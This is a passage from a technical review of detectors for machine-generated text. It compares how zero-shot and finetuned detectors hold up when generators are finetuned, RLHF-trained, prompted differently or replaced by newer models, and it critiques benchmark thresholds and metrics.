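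The control code could matter too. All of CTRL's articles were generated with the code for news, so a retrained detector may have learned the style that CTRL associates with that code. The benchmark has no CTRL articles generated with another code or without the penalty, so there is no way to tell the two causes apart. Pagnoni and colleagues left steered generators out of their experiments, partly because earlier work had not always found that steering made a significant difference.

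### When someone trains the generator further

Finetuning changes a model's parameters, and anyone with suitable texts and enough computing power can do it to an open model. Solaiman and colleagues' zero-shot detector fell to 76% accuracy when they finetuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but still scored the text with the original model. The original model gives typical review words a lower probability than the finetuned model does, so the generated reviews probably scored more like human writing.

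An appendix to Solaiman and colleagues' report describes a similar problem with a finetuned detector. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute finetuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and generated about 50 prompted texts from each model, along with several dozen unprompted ones. Grover's largest detector, which they used through its website without further training, was much less accurate on these texts than on text from the original GPT-2, although the researchers note that the sample was small.

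Finetuning a generator doesn't always defeat a detector. Solaiman and colleagues also cite a study in which Adelani and colleagues finetuned the smallest GPT-2 to write product and restaurant reviews. Grover detected the model's Amazon reviews with 97% accuracy.

Pagnoni and colleagues tested the effect of finetuning on a larger scale with news about COVID-19. A RoBERTa detector trained on the finetuned 1.5B GPT-2's own news was 95.5% accurate. Detectors trained on the original model's web text reached only 69.6% with RoBERTa and 78.6% with ELECTRA. As in Bakhtin and colleagues' experiment, the human texts changed as well as the generator. The news collection also had unusual formatting, such as spaces before punctuation, so some of the drop in accuracy may not be due to finetuning.

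### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers now train nearly all widely used generators further before release. They usually start with supervised finetuning on example answers, then train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust the generator to maximise

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

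Here $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalises the new model, $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$, for differing from the supervised model, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) compared Llama-7B at all three stages on two tasks. The table gives AUCs for a zero-shot detector and a trained one, the commercial GPTZero.

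| Task and detector | Base model | Supervised finetuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that reinforcement learning makes text easier to detect because the output becomes longer and more repetitive. Their conclusion holds for the first task but not the second, where Fast-DetectGPT got worse at each stage and GPTZero performed about as well at the end as at the start.

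Even on the first task, it is hard to say how much the training itself contributed. The base model often gave very short answers, such as "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus". The tuned models' answers were at least three times as long, and both detectors generally do better on longer text. The human texts were experts' answers to biomedical questions, while the machine texts answered all sorts of requests. Each class also had only 100 texts, so each AUC could easily be off by 0.03 or more.

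The source of the training answers may explain why the two tasks differ. For instruction following, the supervised examples came from text-davinci-003, and other language models replaced the human judges. For question answering, people on the StackExchange websites wrote the answers and cast the votes. Training a model to imitate another model's prose could make it easier to detect, as Xu and Zubiaga suggest, and training it on human prose could make it harder to detect. Their experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the tasks also differ in length, topic and the amount of computer code in the answers.

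### Asking for a style or training for it

A user can ask for less machine-like prose in the prompt, without training the model. Xia and colleagues tested six ways of prompting, including asking for the style of one human example, showing three human examples, and having the model criticise and rewrite its own text up to three times to make it more human-like. They trained a detector on the text from each method and tested it on text from the others.

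Prompts with three human examples made much more difference than asking for one example's style or rewriting the text repeatedly, which had relatively minor effects. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the training and test text came from the same kind of prompt, but fell to between 80% and 89% when only the training text or only the test text came from prompts with three examples. These figures are averages over seven models and four kinds of text, and accuracy was much lower for some combinations.

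Finetuning on human writing has a far larger effect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the commercial detector Pangram classified 97% of literary passages from models that had only been prompted as machine-generated, but just 3% of passages from finetuned models. Among the prompted models' passages, readers with graduate training in creative writing tended to prefer those Pangram scored as less machine-like.

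Pangram may only need retraining on text from such generators. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested retraining with Twitter posts. Its "idealized" detectors had further training on the same kind of text they had to detect, but finetuning GPT-4o on a larger set of posts still lowered their accuracy by almost 30 points. People's accuracy at telling human posts from machine ones also fell, from 61.2% with the original model to 53.9% with a finetuned one. They had expected machine posts to be formal, generic and full of hashtags, and the finetuned model no longer wrote that way.

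Posts this short are difficult for any detector, so the loss might be smaller on essays or articles. But the detector was trained on the same generator it was tested on, so a mismatch between generators doesn't explain its errors. Finetuning the generator seems to have removed some of the difference between human and machine text that a detector needs.

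## Do zero-shot or finetuned detectors hold up better on recent models?

On text from recent models, a finetuned detector usually does better than a zero-shot one if it was trained on similar text. Without retraining, neither kind is consistently better, and the result can depend on how a study sets its thresholds.

MAGE (2023) and RAID (2024), which came between the GPT-2 experiments and current ones, both tested zero-shot and finetuned detectors on text from many generators. Xia and colleagues cite MAGE among the studies in which detectors trained on one task or domain often failed on others. According to *OpenTuringBench*, RAID showed that text from open models is very difficult to detect, especially if the model had no chat training.

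### Changing one condition at a time

*OpenTuringBench* tests several kinds of change separately. It prompts seven open models to write new articles from the headlines, categories and dates of about 41,000 HuffPost articles from 2012 to 2022. The models are chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Phi-3, SOLAR and NeuralChat, with about 4 to 11 billion parameters. They ran at temperature 0.01, so they almost always picked the most likely token.

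The zero-shot detectors scored text with GPT-2 medium. A logistic regression fitted on the benchmark's training texts converted most of their scores into classifications. For a single score, this amounts to choosing a threshold using labelled text from the same seven generators.

The detectors were then tested on text from a new model (Yi-1.5-9B-Chat), text sampled at higher temperatures, essays instead of news, and human articles that a model had continued. The table shows the percentage of machine texts that each detector caught. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

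| Detector | False positive rate | Familiar models | Unseen model | Temperature 1.0 | Essays | Continued human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 19 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 34.2 | 98.5 | 46.1 |
| Likelihood combined with log-rank | 20 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 33.3 | 98.5 | 53.6 |
| DistilBERT, finetuned | under 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 1.1 |
| DeTeCtive, finetuned | about 1 or less | 97.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 12.7 |
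| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 3 | 76.7 | 82.5 | 12.3 | 56.8 | 7.5 |

Judging by F1, log-likelihood seems to get worse on the unseen model, falling from 0.981 to 0.911. But the main test set has seven machine texts for every human one, while the unseen-model set has about one. With $M$ machine texts and $H$ human texts,

$$\text{FPR}=\text{TPR}\times\frac{M}{H}\times\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}}-1\right)$$

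On the familiar models, precision is 0.973 and recall is 0.989, which gives a false positive rate of 0.989 × 7 × 0.0277, or 19%. On the unseen model, precision is 0.837 and recall is 0.999, which also gives about 19%. The detector makes the same mistakes on human articles in both tests, but they lower precision more when there are fewer machine texts. Its F1 therefore falls on the unseen model, even though it catches slightly more of the machine texts.

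The same calculation explains the F1 drops of the other zero-shot scores. So neither kind of detector failed to transfer to a new model in this test, though Yi was a fairly easy test because it shares Llama's architecture. Switching to the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen also made little difference to log-likelihood or the finetuned DistilBERT.

Raising the temperature hurts zero-shot detection much more than finetuned detection. Log-likelihood catches 90.5% of machine texts at a temperature of 0.7 but only 34.2% at 1.0, because its threshold was set on nearly greedy text and it classifies less predictable text as human. It also flags 19% of human articles, so at 1.0 it does little better than flagging articles at random. The finetuned DistilBERT still catches 98% at 1.0, although its training data included no text generated at that temperature.

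The order reverses on continued human text, where log-likelihood catches 46% and the finetuned DistilBERT about 1%. This comparison favours log-likelihood, because its threshold allows many more false alarms. Still, log-likelihood flags these texts more than twice as often as human articles, so its score helps somewhat to tell them apart. DistilBERT might do better with a lower threshold, but the benchmark doesn't include the AUCs needed to check.

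Zero-shot scores have no such advantage when a model revises a human article instead of continuing it. Log-likelihood catches 30% of the revised articles and DistilBERT 13%, but each rate is only 11 to 13 percentage points above the detector's own false positive rate. The two kinds of detector fail differently on temperature and on continued text, but both do badly on revised text.

The essay test contains no human essays, so a detector that flags everything would score 100%. The entropy detector flags 99.9% of the essays, but it also flags about 94% of human news articles.

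The table's figures for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector probably come from the off-the-shelf version, although the benchmark's developers say they finetuned the existing classifiers on their training set. In a separate task, the detector had to identify each text's author as "human" or one of seven models, and it reached an F1 of 0.990. A detector that accurate should not miss 23% of machine texts in the table's simpler task.

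In the paper's summary, every detector has an F1 above 0.9 on the main test, but the detailed results include scores of 0.866 and 0.766. An F1 above 0.9 is also less impressive than it sounds, since labelling every text as machine-written would give 0.933 on this test set.

### From ChatGPT to five other models

Baidya and colleagues tested a harder form of transfer, using detectors trained on only one generator. They ran their five detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers in HC3, without retraining, on answers from TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. Each model answered 200 questions from HC3 and 200 from ELI5.

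RoBERTa transferred very well on HC3 questions, with AUCs between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five models, but other combinations did worse. The last column below gives the percentage of human answers that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of machine answers.

| Detector | Generator | Questions | AUC | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Llama-3.1-8B | HC3 | 0.993 | 3.0 |
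| BERT | TinyLlama-1.1B | HC3 | 0.960 | 16.5 |
| BERT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | HC3 | 0.917 | 33.5 |
| DistilBERT | Llama-2-13B | ELI5 | 0.985 | 5.5 |
| RoBERTa | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ELI5 | 0.858 | 41.0 |
| DistilBERT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | ELI5 | 0.845 | 44.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | TinyLlama-1.1B | ELI5 | 0.500 | 59.5 |

BERT has an AUC of 0.917 on the small Qwen model, but catching 95% of that model's answers would mean wrongly flagging a third of the human writers. The false positive rates here are measured at a fixed recall, whereas a teacher or an editor would want recall measured at a fixed false positive rate. Recall at a false positive rate of 1% can't be calculated from these figures.

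On ELI5 questions, DeBERTa's AUC was between 0.499 and 0.607 for all five models. Since it was low for every model, the change of question source seems a likelier cause than any one model's style. That change can't fully explain the low scores, though, because the same detector had scored 0.88 on Mistral's answers to ELI5 questions.

Baidya and colleagues found that detectors lost the most AUC, up to 0.085, on the two Qwen models, even though those models' answers were the most similar to ChatGPT's. They measured similarity by comparing the vectors that DeBERTa computes for each model's answers. All six correlations between distance from ChatGPT and loss in AUC were negative, but only one was statistically significant. With just five generators, this is weak evidence that text similar to ChatGPT's is harder to detect, but it does count against using such a distance to predict which generators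 a detector can handle.

Detectors don't always transfer well between models that share a family name. In a further test, the researchers trained simple classifiers on sentence vectors from a separate, unmodified network. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B text had an AUC of 0.941 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one trained on Llama-2-13B text fell from 0.992 on its own generator to 0.818 on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have different training recipes, so they count as separate families.

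The benchmark also includes zero-shot detectors that use perplexity under GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. It reports their results for ChatGPT and Mistral but not for the five additional models. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. Under the smallest GPT-2 model, ChatGPT's answers had a median perplexity of 11, compared with 44 for human answers to the same questions.

Baidya and colleagues use the term "polarity inversion" to describe machine-generated text having lower perplexity than human text. This is an inversion only if detectors are expected to treat high perplexity as a sign of machine text, and likelihood detectors have treated predictable text as machine-written since 2019.

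### How the threshold can decide the winner

One of Baidya and colleagues' tests allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of detector. The finetuned detectors were trained on ChatGPT's answers in HC3 and tested on Mistral's answers to ELI5 questions, so both the generator and the questions were new to them. The perplexity detector wasn't trained on either set of answers.

| Detector | AUC | Accuracy, % |
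|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.974 | 79.7 |
| ELECTRA | 0.960 | 84.9 |
| DistilBERT | 0.958 | 88.4 |
| BERT | 0.949 | 84.0 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 XL | 0.931 | 86.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.876 | 57.3 |

Four of the five finetuned detectors have a higher AUC than perplexity, but perplexity is more accurate than four of the five. RoBERTa has the highest AUC but comes fifth in accuracy, because it gives many human answers a high probability of being machine-generated.

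The two columns disagree because the detectors got their thresholds in different ways. The finetuned detectors apparently used the standard cut-off, a machine probability of 0.5. For perplexity, the researchers chose the threshold on the labelled test texts themselves, at the point that maximises Youden's J:

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

This threshold gives the best balance between catching machine texts and avoiding false alarms on human ones, but someone who needs a detector wouldn't have the labels to find it. Perplexity's 86.6% accuracy is therefore optimistic. Choosing RoBERTa's threshold the same way would almost certainly raise its accuracy well above 79.7%.

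Baidya and colleagues also chose among four ways of converting perplexity to a score between 0 and 1, again by performance on the test data. This should matter much less, because the conversions mostly preserve the order of the texts and AUC depends only on that order.

The result is closer in the opposite direction, with training on Mistral and testing on ChatGPT. The best perplexity detector has an AUC of 0.917, behind RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilBERT but ahead of BERT and DeBERTa. Finetuned detectors therefore rank texts better in these tests, at least with a good base model, but they can classify texts poorly until someone resets their thresholds for the new texts.

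### Can linguistic features explain failed transfer?

The study by Xia and colleagues crosses seven models with six prompting strategies and four kinds of text, giving about 504,000 machine texts. It tests only finetuned detectors, so it doesn't show whether zero-shot detectors would have done better, but the 80 linguistic features it measures offer some clues to why transfer fails.

Detectors trained on Qwen and Solar text transferred poorly to Llama text. Xia and colleagues attribute this to linguistic profiles that Qwen and Solar share but Llama does not. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts also did worse on news than those trained on reviews or answers to questions. To explain this, the researchers point to the passive voice, which is common in abstracts.

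The evidence for these explanations is stronger for some kinds of transfer than for others. Testing 80 features is bound to produce some correlations by chance, so Xia and colleagues repeated the analysis with a strict correction for this. For transfer between models, 15 features remained significant for the DeBERTa detectors and 28 for the RoBERTa ones. For transfer between prompts, two remained significant for DeBERTa and three for RoBERTa. No features remained significant for transfer between kinds of text, so the passive-voice explanation is only tentative.

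Some individual combinations gave much stronger correlations. For Llama's product reviews, accuracy across prompts had a correlation of about 0.75 with the number of short sentences. This is the highest of 80 correlations, each computed from 36 accuracy figures. It is well above the highest value of around 0.4 that chance alone could easily produce, but many of the study's other setting-specific correlations are unremarkable by that standard.

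The way the study defines a shift may also hide some causes. For each feature, let $g$ be the average difference between human and machine texts in a collection. The shift from collection A to collection B is then

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=g_A-g_B=-\Delta_{B\to A}$$

If a detector trained on A loses 20 points of accuracy on B, and one trained on B loses 20 points on A, the shift has opposite signs in the two directions but the loss is the same, so the two cases cancel out in the correlation. As defined, the measure can detect only features that make transfer worse in one direction than the other. The absolute size of the shift would be a better test of whether a mismatch harms detection.

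### The models of 2026

Few detection benchmarks include the newest commercial models. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, covers GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. It starts with 5,000 human texts, split equally between news, law, answers to questions, encyclopedia articles and literature. The six models produced about 240,000 variants of these texts, some entirely machine-written and others mixed with human text.

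Yang and colleagues ran ten zero-shot detectors and seven finetuned ones without further training. The table gives AUCs for nine of them. For the "topic only" texts, the model received little more than a title and a target length. The "detailed" prompts added facts from the human text, such as names and the order of events, and instructions on style. "Rewritten" texts are human texts that a model reworked thoroughly. For the last column, a model replaced the final 15 to 35% of a human text.

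| Detector | Kind | Topic only | Detailed | Rewritten | New ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDetect | zero-shot | 0.906 | 0.842 | 0.773 | 0.777 |
| Binoculars | zero-shot | 0.867 | 0.752 | 0.648 | 0.634 |
| Log-likelihood | zero-shot | 0.758 | 0.694 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | zero-shot | 0.727 | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.637 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | finetuned | 0.998 | 0.771 | 0.634 | 0.808 |
| ReMoDetect | finetuned | 0.879 | 0.807 | 0.800 | 0.706 |
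| MAGE's Longformer | finetuned | 0.877 | 0.649 | 0.542 | 0.546 |
| ChatGPT detector | finetuned | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.599 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | finetuned | 0.482 | 0.487 | 0.582 | 0.421 |

SpecDetect is a recent zero-shot method that measures how strongly token probabilities fluctuate through a text. BLOOMZ-3B is a multilingual model finetuned on a mixture of human and machine texts, and ReMoDetect builds on a reward model of the kind used to train chatbots.

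The finetuned BLOOMZ-3B detects texts almost perfectly when the prompt gives only a topic, even though the six generators are very recent. With detailed prompts, its AUC drops to 0.771, below the 0.842 of the zero-shot SpecDetect. Both tests use the same generators, so a new prompt hurts BLOOMZ-3B far more than new models do. Across all 17 detectors, the zero-shot ones score slightly higher on average, at 0.76 against 0.73 with topic-only prompts and 0.69 against 0.62 with detailed ones.

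Those averages are weak evidence about the two approaches in general, because the finetuned group includes detectors that were never suited to the task. OpenAI trained its detector on English web pages and GPT-2 samples, so the detector's failure on Chinese text from 2026 could come from the language, the generators or both. The zero-shot group also includes a weak detector, entropy, which has an AUC of 0.30 on topic-only texts. Reversing its score would raise the AUC to 0.70. These generators evidently produce text with unusually low entropy, as Gehrmann and colleagues expected in 2019.

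Detector performance also varies widely with the kind of text. Averaged over the benchmark's four ways of producing text, SpecDetect's AUC is 0.958 on law and 0.675 on literature, while BLOOMZ-3B's ranges from 0.894 on news to 0.594 on literature. Binoculars ranks first of the 17 detectors on literature, at 0.809, but seventh on answers to questions, at 0.702.

### Results at a 1% false positive rate

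Yang and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed 1% false positive rate. On a balanced test set, recall is then 2 × accuracy − 0.99. The benchmark's sets are close to balanced, so this formula gives a fair estimate of recall.

| Detector | Topic only: AUC | Topic only: caught at 1% | New ending: AUC | New ending: caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-3B | 0.998 | about 97% | 0.808 | about 6% |
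| MAGE's Longformer | 0.877 | about 14% | 0.546 | under 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.758 | about 14% | 0.651 | about 6% |

BLOOMZ-3B remains excellent on topic-only texts. Longformer and log-likelihood catch the same small share of them, even though Longformer's AUC is much higher. On texts with a new ending, BLOOMZ-3B has a higher AUC than SpecDetect, but SpecDetect catches more of them (about 14%) at this false positive rate. A user who can tolerate few false accusations could therefore choose the wrong detector by looking only at AUC.

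Allowing more false positives helps only a little. At a false positive rate of 5%, SpecDetect catches about 32% of the texts with a machine-written ending, and BLOOMZ-3B catches about 20%. Most of each text is still human-written, so the detectors have little machine-generated text to detect.

None of these four benchmarks tests a commercial detector. Baidya and colleagues write that it remains unclear how well commercial tools generalise across model families. The earlier results for GPTZero and Pangram come from narrower experiments and don't show how either would compare with SpecDetect or BLOOMZ-3B on 2026 models.

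### Training on one current model and testing on another

Yang and colleagues also trained two detectors on each of the six generators in turn and tested them on all six. One was a Chinese RoBERTa classifier. The other, IMBD, trains its scoring model to assign higher probability to machine-like text and then computes a probability score similar to Fast-DetectGPT's, so it combines features of finetuned and zero-shot detectors.

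The RoBERTa classifier and IMBD both did well on the generator they were trained on, but their transfer to the others depended on both the detector and the generator. GPT-5.5 was the best source of training text for the classifier but the worst for IMBD, so none of the six generators was best for both. Training on Kimi K2.6 clearly hurt the classifier's transfer but had no comparable effect on IMBD.

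Results were similarly uneven when the kind of text changed. The RoBERTa classifier averaged 87.5% accuracy on the other four domains after training on news, but 79.9% after training on answers to questions, including just 61.8% on legal texts.

Yang and colleagues picked the threshold for each combination in these transfer tests by maximising Youden's J on the labelled test texts. The accuracies therefore show how well a detector could do if somebody recalibrated it for each new generator or domain. Accuracy would probably be lower, perhaps much lower, with a threshold carried over from training, as RoBERTa's result on Mistral's answers suggests.

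### The studies side by side

| Study | What the finetuned detectors had seen | Tested on | Which kind did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenTuringBench* | news from seven open models, temperature 0.01 | news from an unseen model | finetuned: similar recall, far fewer false alarms |
| *OpenTuringBench* | the same | the same models at temperature 1.0 | finetuned, by a wide margin |
| *OpenTuringBench* | the same | human articles continued by a model | zero-shot, but with about 19% false positives |
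| Baidya and colleagues | ChatGPT's answers | Mistral's answers to other questions | finetuned by AUC; perplexity by accuracy, with its threshold picked on the test data |
| Baidya and colleagues | ChatGPT's answers | answers from five other models | finetuned only: AUC from 0.50 to 0.99 |
| Xia and colleagues | one model, prompt and kind of text at a time | other models, prompts or kinds of text | finetuned only: weakest when the kind of text changed |
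| Yang and colleagues | other collections, used off the shelf | six models of 2026, topic-only prompts | finetuned for the best detector; zero-shot on average |
| Yang and colleagues | the same | the same six models, detailed prompts | zero-shot |
| Yang and colleagues | one of the six models at a time | the other five | no purely zero-shot detector; thresholds picked on the test data |

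## How can a detector be prepared for a generator it has not seen?

Labelled text from a new generator is scarce at first. For example, a platform may have only a few fake articles, all from accounts it has already blocked. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues tested how well a detector performs when it is trained on a handful of such examples and plenty of text from a weaker generator in the same family.

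### A few examples from the target

In one experiment, a detector was trained to recognize articles from a target generator, the 1.5B Grover with top-p sampling at p = 0.96. Some of its 5,000 machine-written training articles came from the target, and a smaller Grover supplied the rest, each with a random p between 0.9 and 1. With 16 to 256 articles from the target and the rest from the 355M Grover, accuracy was about 78%. With those 16 to 256 articles alone, it stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 92% as the target's share grew towards all 5,000.

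A few examples from the target generator therefore did not improve accuracy on their own. Accuracy hardly changed between 16 and 256 target examples, so most of the rise to 78% probably came from the related generator's articles.

The 50% score may understate how useful small samples are. If the detector still trained on 5,000 human articles alongside 16 machine ones, it could have labeled everything human and been right on 99.7% of its training texts, but it would then score exactly 50% on a balanced test. A small, balanced training set can work better. In *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*, Khan and Andrews (2026) finetuned RoBERTa on 32 human and 32 machine texts. It did well on news, though its results varied a lot with the sample.

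The related generator in the Grover experiment was also unusually similar to the target. It had the same architecture and training articles, its range of p covered the target's setting, and all the texts were news. The 78% result therefore shows how much a closely related generator helps when the kind of text stays the same.

### More varied and more human-like training text

When no examples from the target generator are available, the obvious remedy is to train the detector on a broader range of text. In the 2023 experiment with 13 models, training on text from multiple generators worked as long as a close relative of each model stayed in the training pool. Training on top-p text helped across sampling methods.

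In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on more generator families while keeping the amount of text fixed. They trained detectors on 12,000 texts from two to five of the families in MAGE and tested them on a family left out of training. Going from two families to five raised a BERT classifier's accuracy from 72.8% to 78.1% on Meta's OPT models, and from 51.2% to 58.1% on Google's FLAN-T5.

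BERT reached 60.9% on FLAN-T5 when trained on six families and several times as much text, and 70.5% when trained on the original MAGE collection. That collection includes models that Pu, Cheng and colleagues had removed as near-duplicates. Two of them are T0 models, which are based on Google's T5, as FLAN-T5 is. Training on text from these related models is a likely reason for the higher score, although the original collection is also larger.

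Song, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAGA-Bench*, changed how the machine texts were written. They took 72,000 English human texts of ten kinds, including news, reviews, Reddit posts and answers to questions, and had 12 generators, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write one counterpart to each. They then produced a second, more human-like set by combining four methods:

- a system prompt that gives the generator one of 80 roles;
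- a separate model that expands the prompt;
- a round in which the generator criticises and rewrites its own text;
- reinforcement learning for the open models, which rewards text that a detector takes for human. This detector learns from other models and other kinds of text, so that the generator can't succeed just by exploiting quirks of its own.

RoBERTa was finetuned on each set and tested on four outside collections. The table gives AUCs, and its last column gives average accuracy at a 5% false positive rate.

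| Detector | M4 | M4GT | MAGE | HC3 | Average AUC | Accuracy at 5%, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, plain machine text | 0.946 | 0.830 | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.829 | 75.7 |
| RoBERTa, human-like machine text | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.646 | 0.981 | 0.875 | 79.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector (base size) | 0.759 | 0.784 | 0.764 | 0.985 | 0.823 | 70.5 |
| Binoculars | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.638 | 0.996 | 0.856 | 82.3 |

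Both training sets contain the same human texts and the same number of machine texts, so the 4.6-point gain comes from how the machine texts were written. Each method alone added two to three points.

How much human-like training text helps seems to depend on the generators. The machine text in HC3 comes from ChatGPT, which resembles the 12 training generators, all recent instruction-tuned models. The machine text in MAGE comes mostly from older models such as OPT and GPT-J. On MAGE, the human-like training text raised accuracy at a 5% false positive rate by only 0.7 points, and OpenAI's 2019 detector had a much higher AUC. Song and colleagues list this small gain among their unexplained results. The human texts also differ between collections, so the tests can't separate the effect of a new generator from that of a new kind of text. The training set already contains some questions and answers,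 so HC3 doesn't test a new kind of text.

Binoculars, with no training on any of this, still had the higher average accuracy at a 5% false positive rate, despite its lower AUC.

### Separating general traits from a generator's own

Another approach changes what the detector learns from the same texts. Some traits of machine text may be common to all generators while others belong to one, and a detector that relied only on the common ones should transfer better. Pu, Cheng and colleagues try to split the two. BERT turns a text into a vector, and two small networks each compress it further. One has to predict "human" or "machine", and the other has to predict which generator wrote the text. The compression follows the information bottleneck principle:

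$$\min\;\big[-I(z;y)+\beta\,I(x;z)\big]$$

$I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $x$ is the text, $y$ is the label and $z$ is the compressed vector. The first term rewards keeping information that predicts the label, and the second penalises keeping anything else about the text. During training, the program also mixes generator traits from other texts into the detection vector, which must still yield the right label. The last stage penalises the detection vector if a classifier can identify the generator from it.

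The table gives accuracy in percent when a detector trains on six families and faces the seventh.

| Family left out | Fast-DetectGPT | BERT | Two-branch method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 68.9 |
| GPT (GPT-3 versions and ChatGPT) | 70.0 | 78.6 | 82.7 |
| LLaMA | 73.4 | 83.1 | 88.0 |
| OPT | 74.6 | 82.1 | 89.1 |
| GLM-130B | 69.9 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| BLOOM | 79.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | 77.0 | 96.7 | 97.2 |

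The paper's headline gain of 24.2 points is over Fast-DetectGPT on GLM-130B. The method's lead over an ordinary BERT classifier is 1.7 points on GLM-130B and averages 3.8 points across all seven families.

Leaving out a whole family is a harder test than Grover's, but several of these families are base models of similar age that were trained on similar web text, which may be why plain BERT reaches 96% on some of them. The two-branch method did much worse on newer generators, with an accuracy of 61.8% on GPT-4, 68.7% on GPT-5, 57.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71.0% on DeepSeek-R1. These scores are 5 to 9 points better than BERT's, but too close to guessing to be of much use. The experiment doesn't test a change of text type, because the researchers balanced the types across families.

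DeTeCtive, the nearest-neighbour method of Guo and colleagues, uses contrastive training to make the differences between generators more visible. Users can add a new generator's texts to the stored examples without retraining the network. Until they do, the method can detect those texts only if the network places them closer to a known generator's texts than to human ones.

The evidence that lookup transfers better is weak. In *OpenTuringBench*, DeTeCtive only matched an ordinary finetuned DistilBERT on the unseen model, and it detected fewer of the essays.

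DETree, a newer detector that also compares texts with stored references, had the best AUC (0.94) of the 12 detectors that Song and colleagues ran on their plain texts. It ranked these texts well even though they were new to it, but its default threshold didn't suit them. At that threshold, it flagged 99.9% of the machine texts and 84% of the human ones.

### Recalibrating zero-shot scores

A log-likelihood score averages over tokens as if each one were separate evidence. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, and that scores jump around most at the start of a text. Their calibration uses both facts. It converts each token's score into a probability that the token is machine-written, then adjusts that probability towards those of its neighbours, ten times over. It also gives the token at position $t$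 the weight

$$\beta(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-30)}}$$

which is almost 0 at the 20th token, one half at the 30th and almost 1 at the 40th.

The procedure learns just four numbers, which control how strongly neighbours influence each other. Because it learns them from labelled texts, the resulting detector is no longer strictly zero-shot. In one test, Wu and colleagues learned the numbers from student essays and essays by the open model GPT4All, with GPT-2 as the scoring model. The table shows the percentage of machine essays caught at a 1% false positive rate.

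| Generator | Log-likelihood | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4All (used in training) | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 90 |
| ChatGPT-turbo | 74 | 96 |
| ChatGLM | 93 | 97 |
| Dolly | 21 | 55 |
| Claude | 12 | 40 |

Average AUC rose only from 0.962 to 0.978, so it reflects little of the improvement. The generators come from different developers, but all are instruction-tuned. The gain was smaller on DetectRL, a harder benchmark, where the average share of machine-generated text caught rose from 25% to 31% and the share for ChatGPT stayed at about 10%.

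Training only four numbers can still overfit a detector to one generator. For Fast-DetectGPT, the same training on GPT4All essays raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.87 on GPT4All, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.59 on Claude and from 0.89 to 0.63 on ChatGPT-turbo.

Wu and colleagues tested a change of text type, with Google's PaLM as the only generator. They learned the four numbers on one type of text (scientific abstracts, stories, news summaries or reviews) and applied them to the other three. Calibration still helped in most combinations. Most of the failures came from training on news summaries. Neighbouring tokens have less similar scores in such dense prose, so calibration trained on them smoothed too little.

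### Combining several kinds of evidence

Ghostbuster (2023) takes its features from several weak language models, so it doesn't need the suspected generator's probabilities. A search selects useful combinations of these features, and a logistic regression uses them to classify the text. Both steps learn from labelled texts, so the training generators and topics can still affect the result.

Khan and Andrews combine three kinds of evidence and need far fewer examples. Their detector uses a network that represents writing style, two zero-shot scores (log-rank and Fast-DetectGPT), and eight simple counts, such as the number of sentences and the density of punctuation. Each kind of evidence has its own classifier, and a logistic regression combines the three probabilities. An edit that disguises the token probabilities may leave the style and structure intact.

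The classifiers are Gaussian processes, which judge a new text by its similarity to labelled ones. For each text a Gaussian process gives an estimate $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which grows as the text gets less like the examples. The machine probability is

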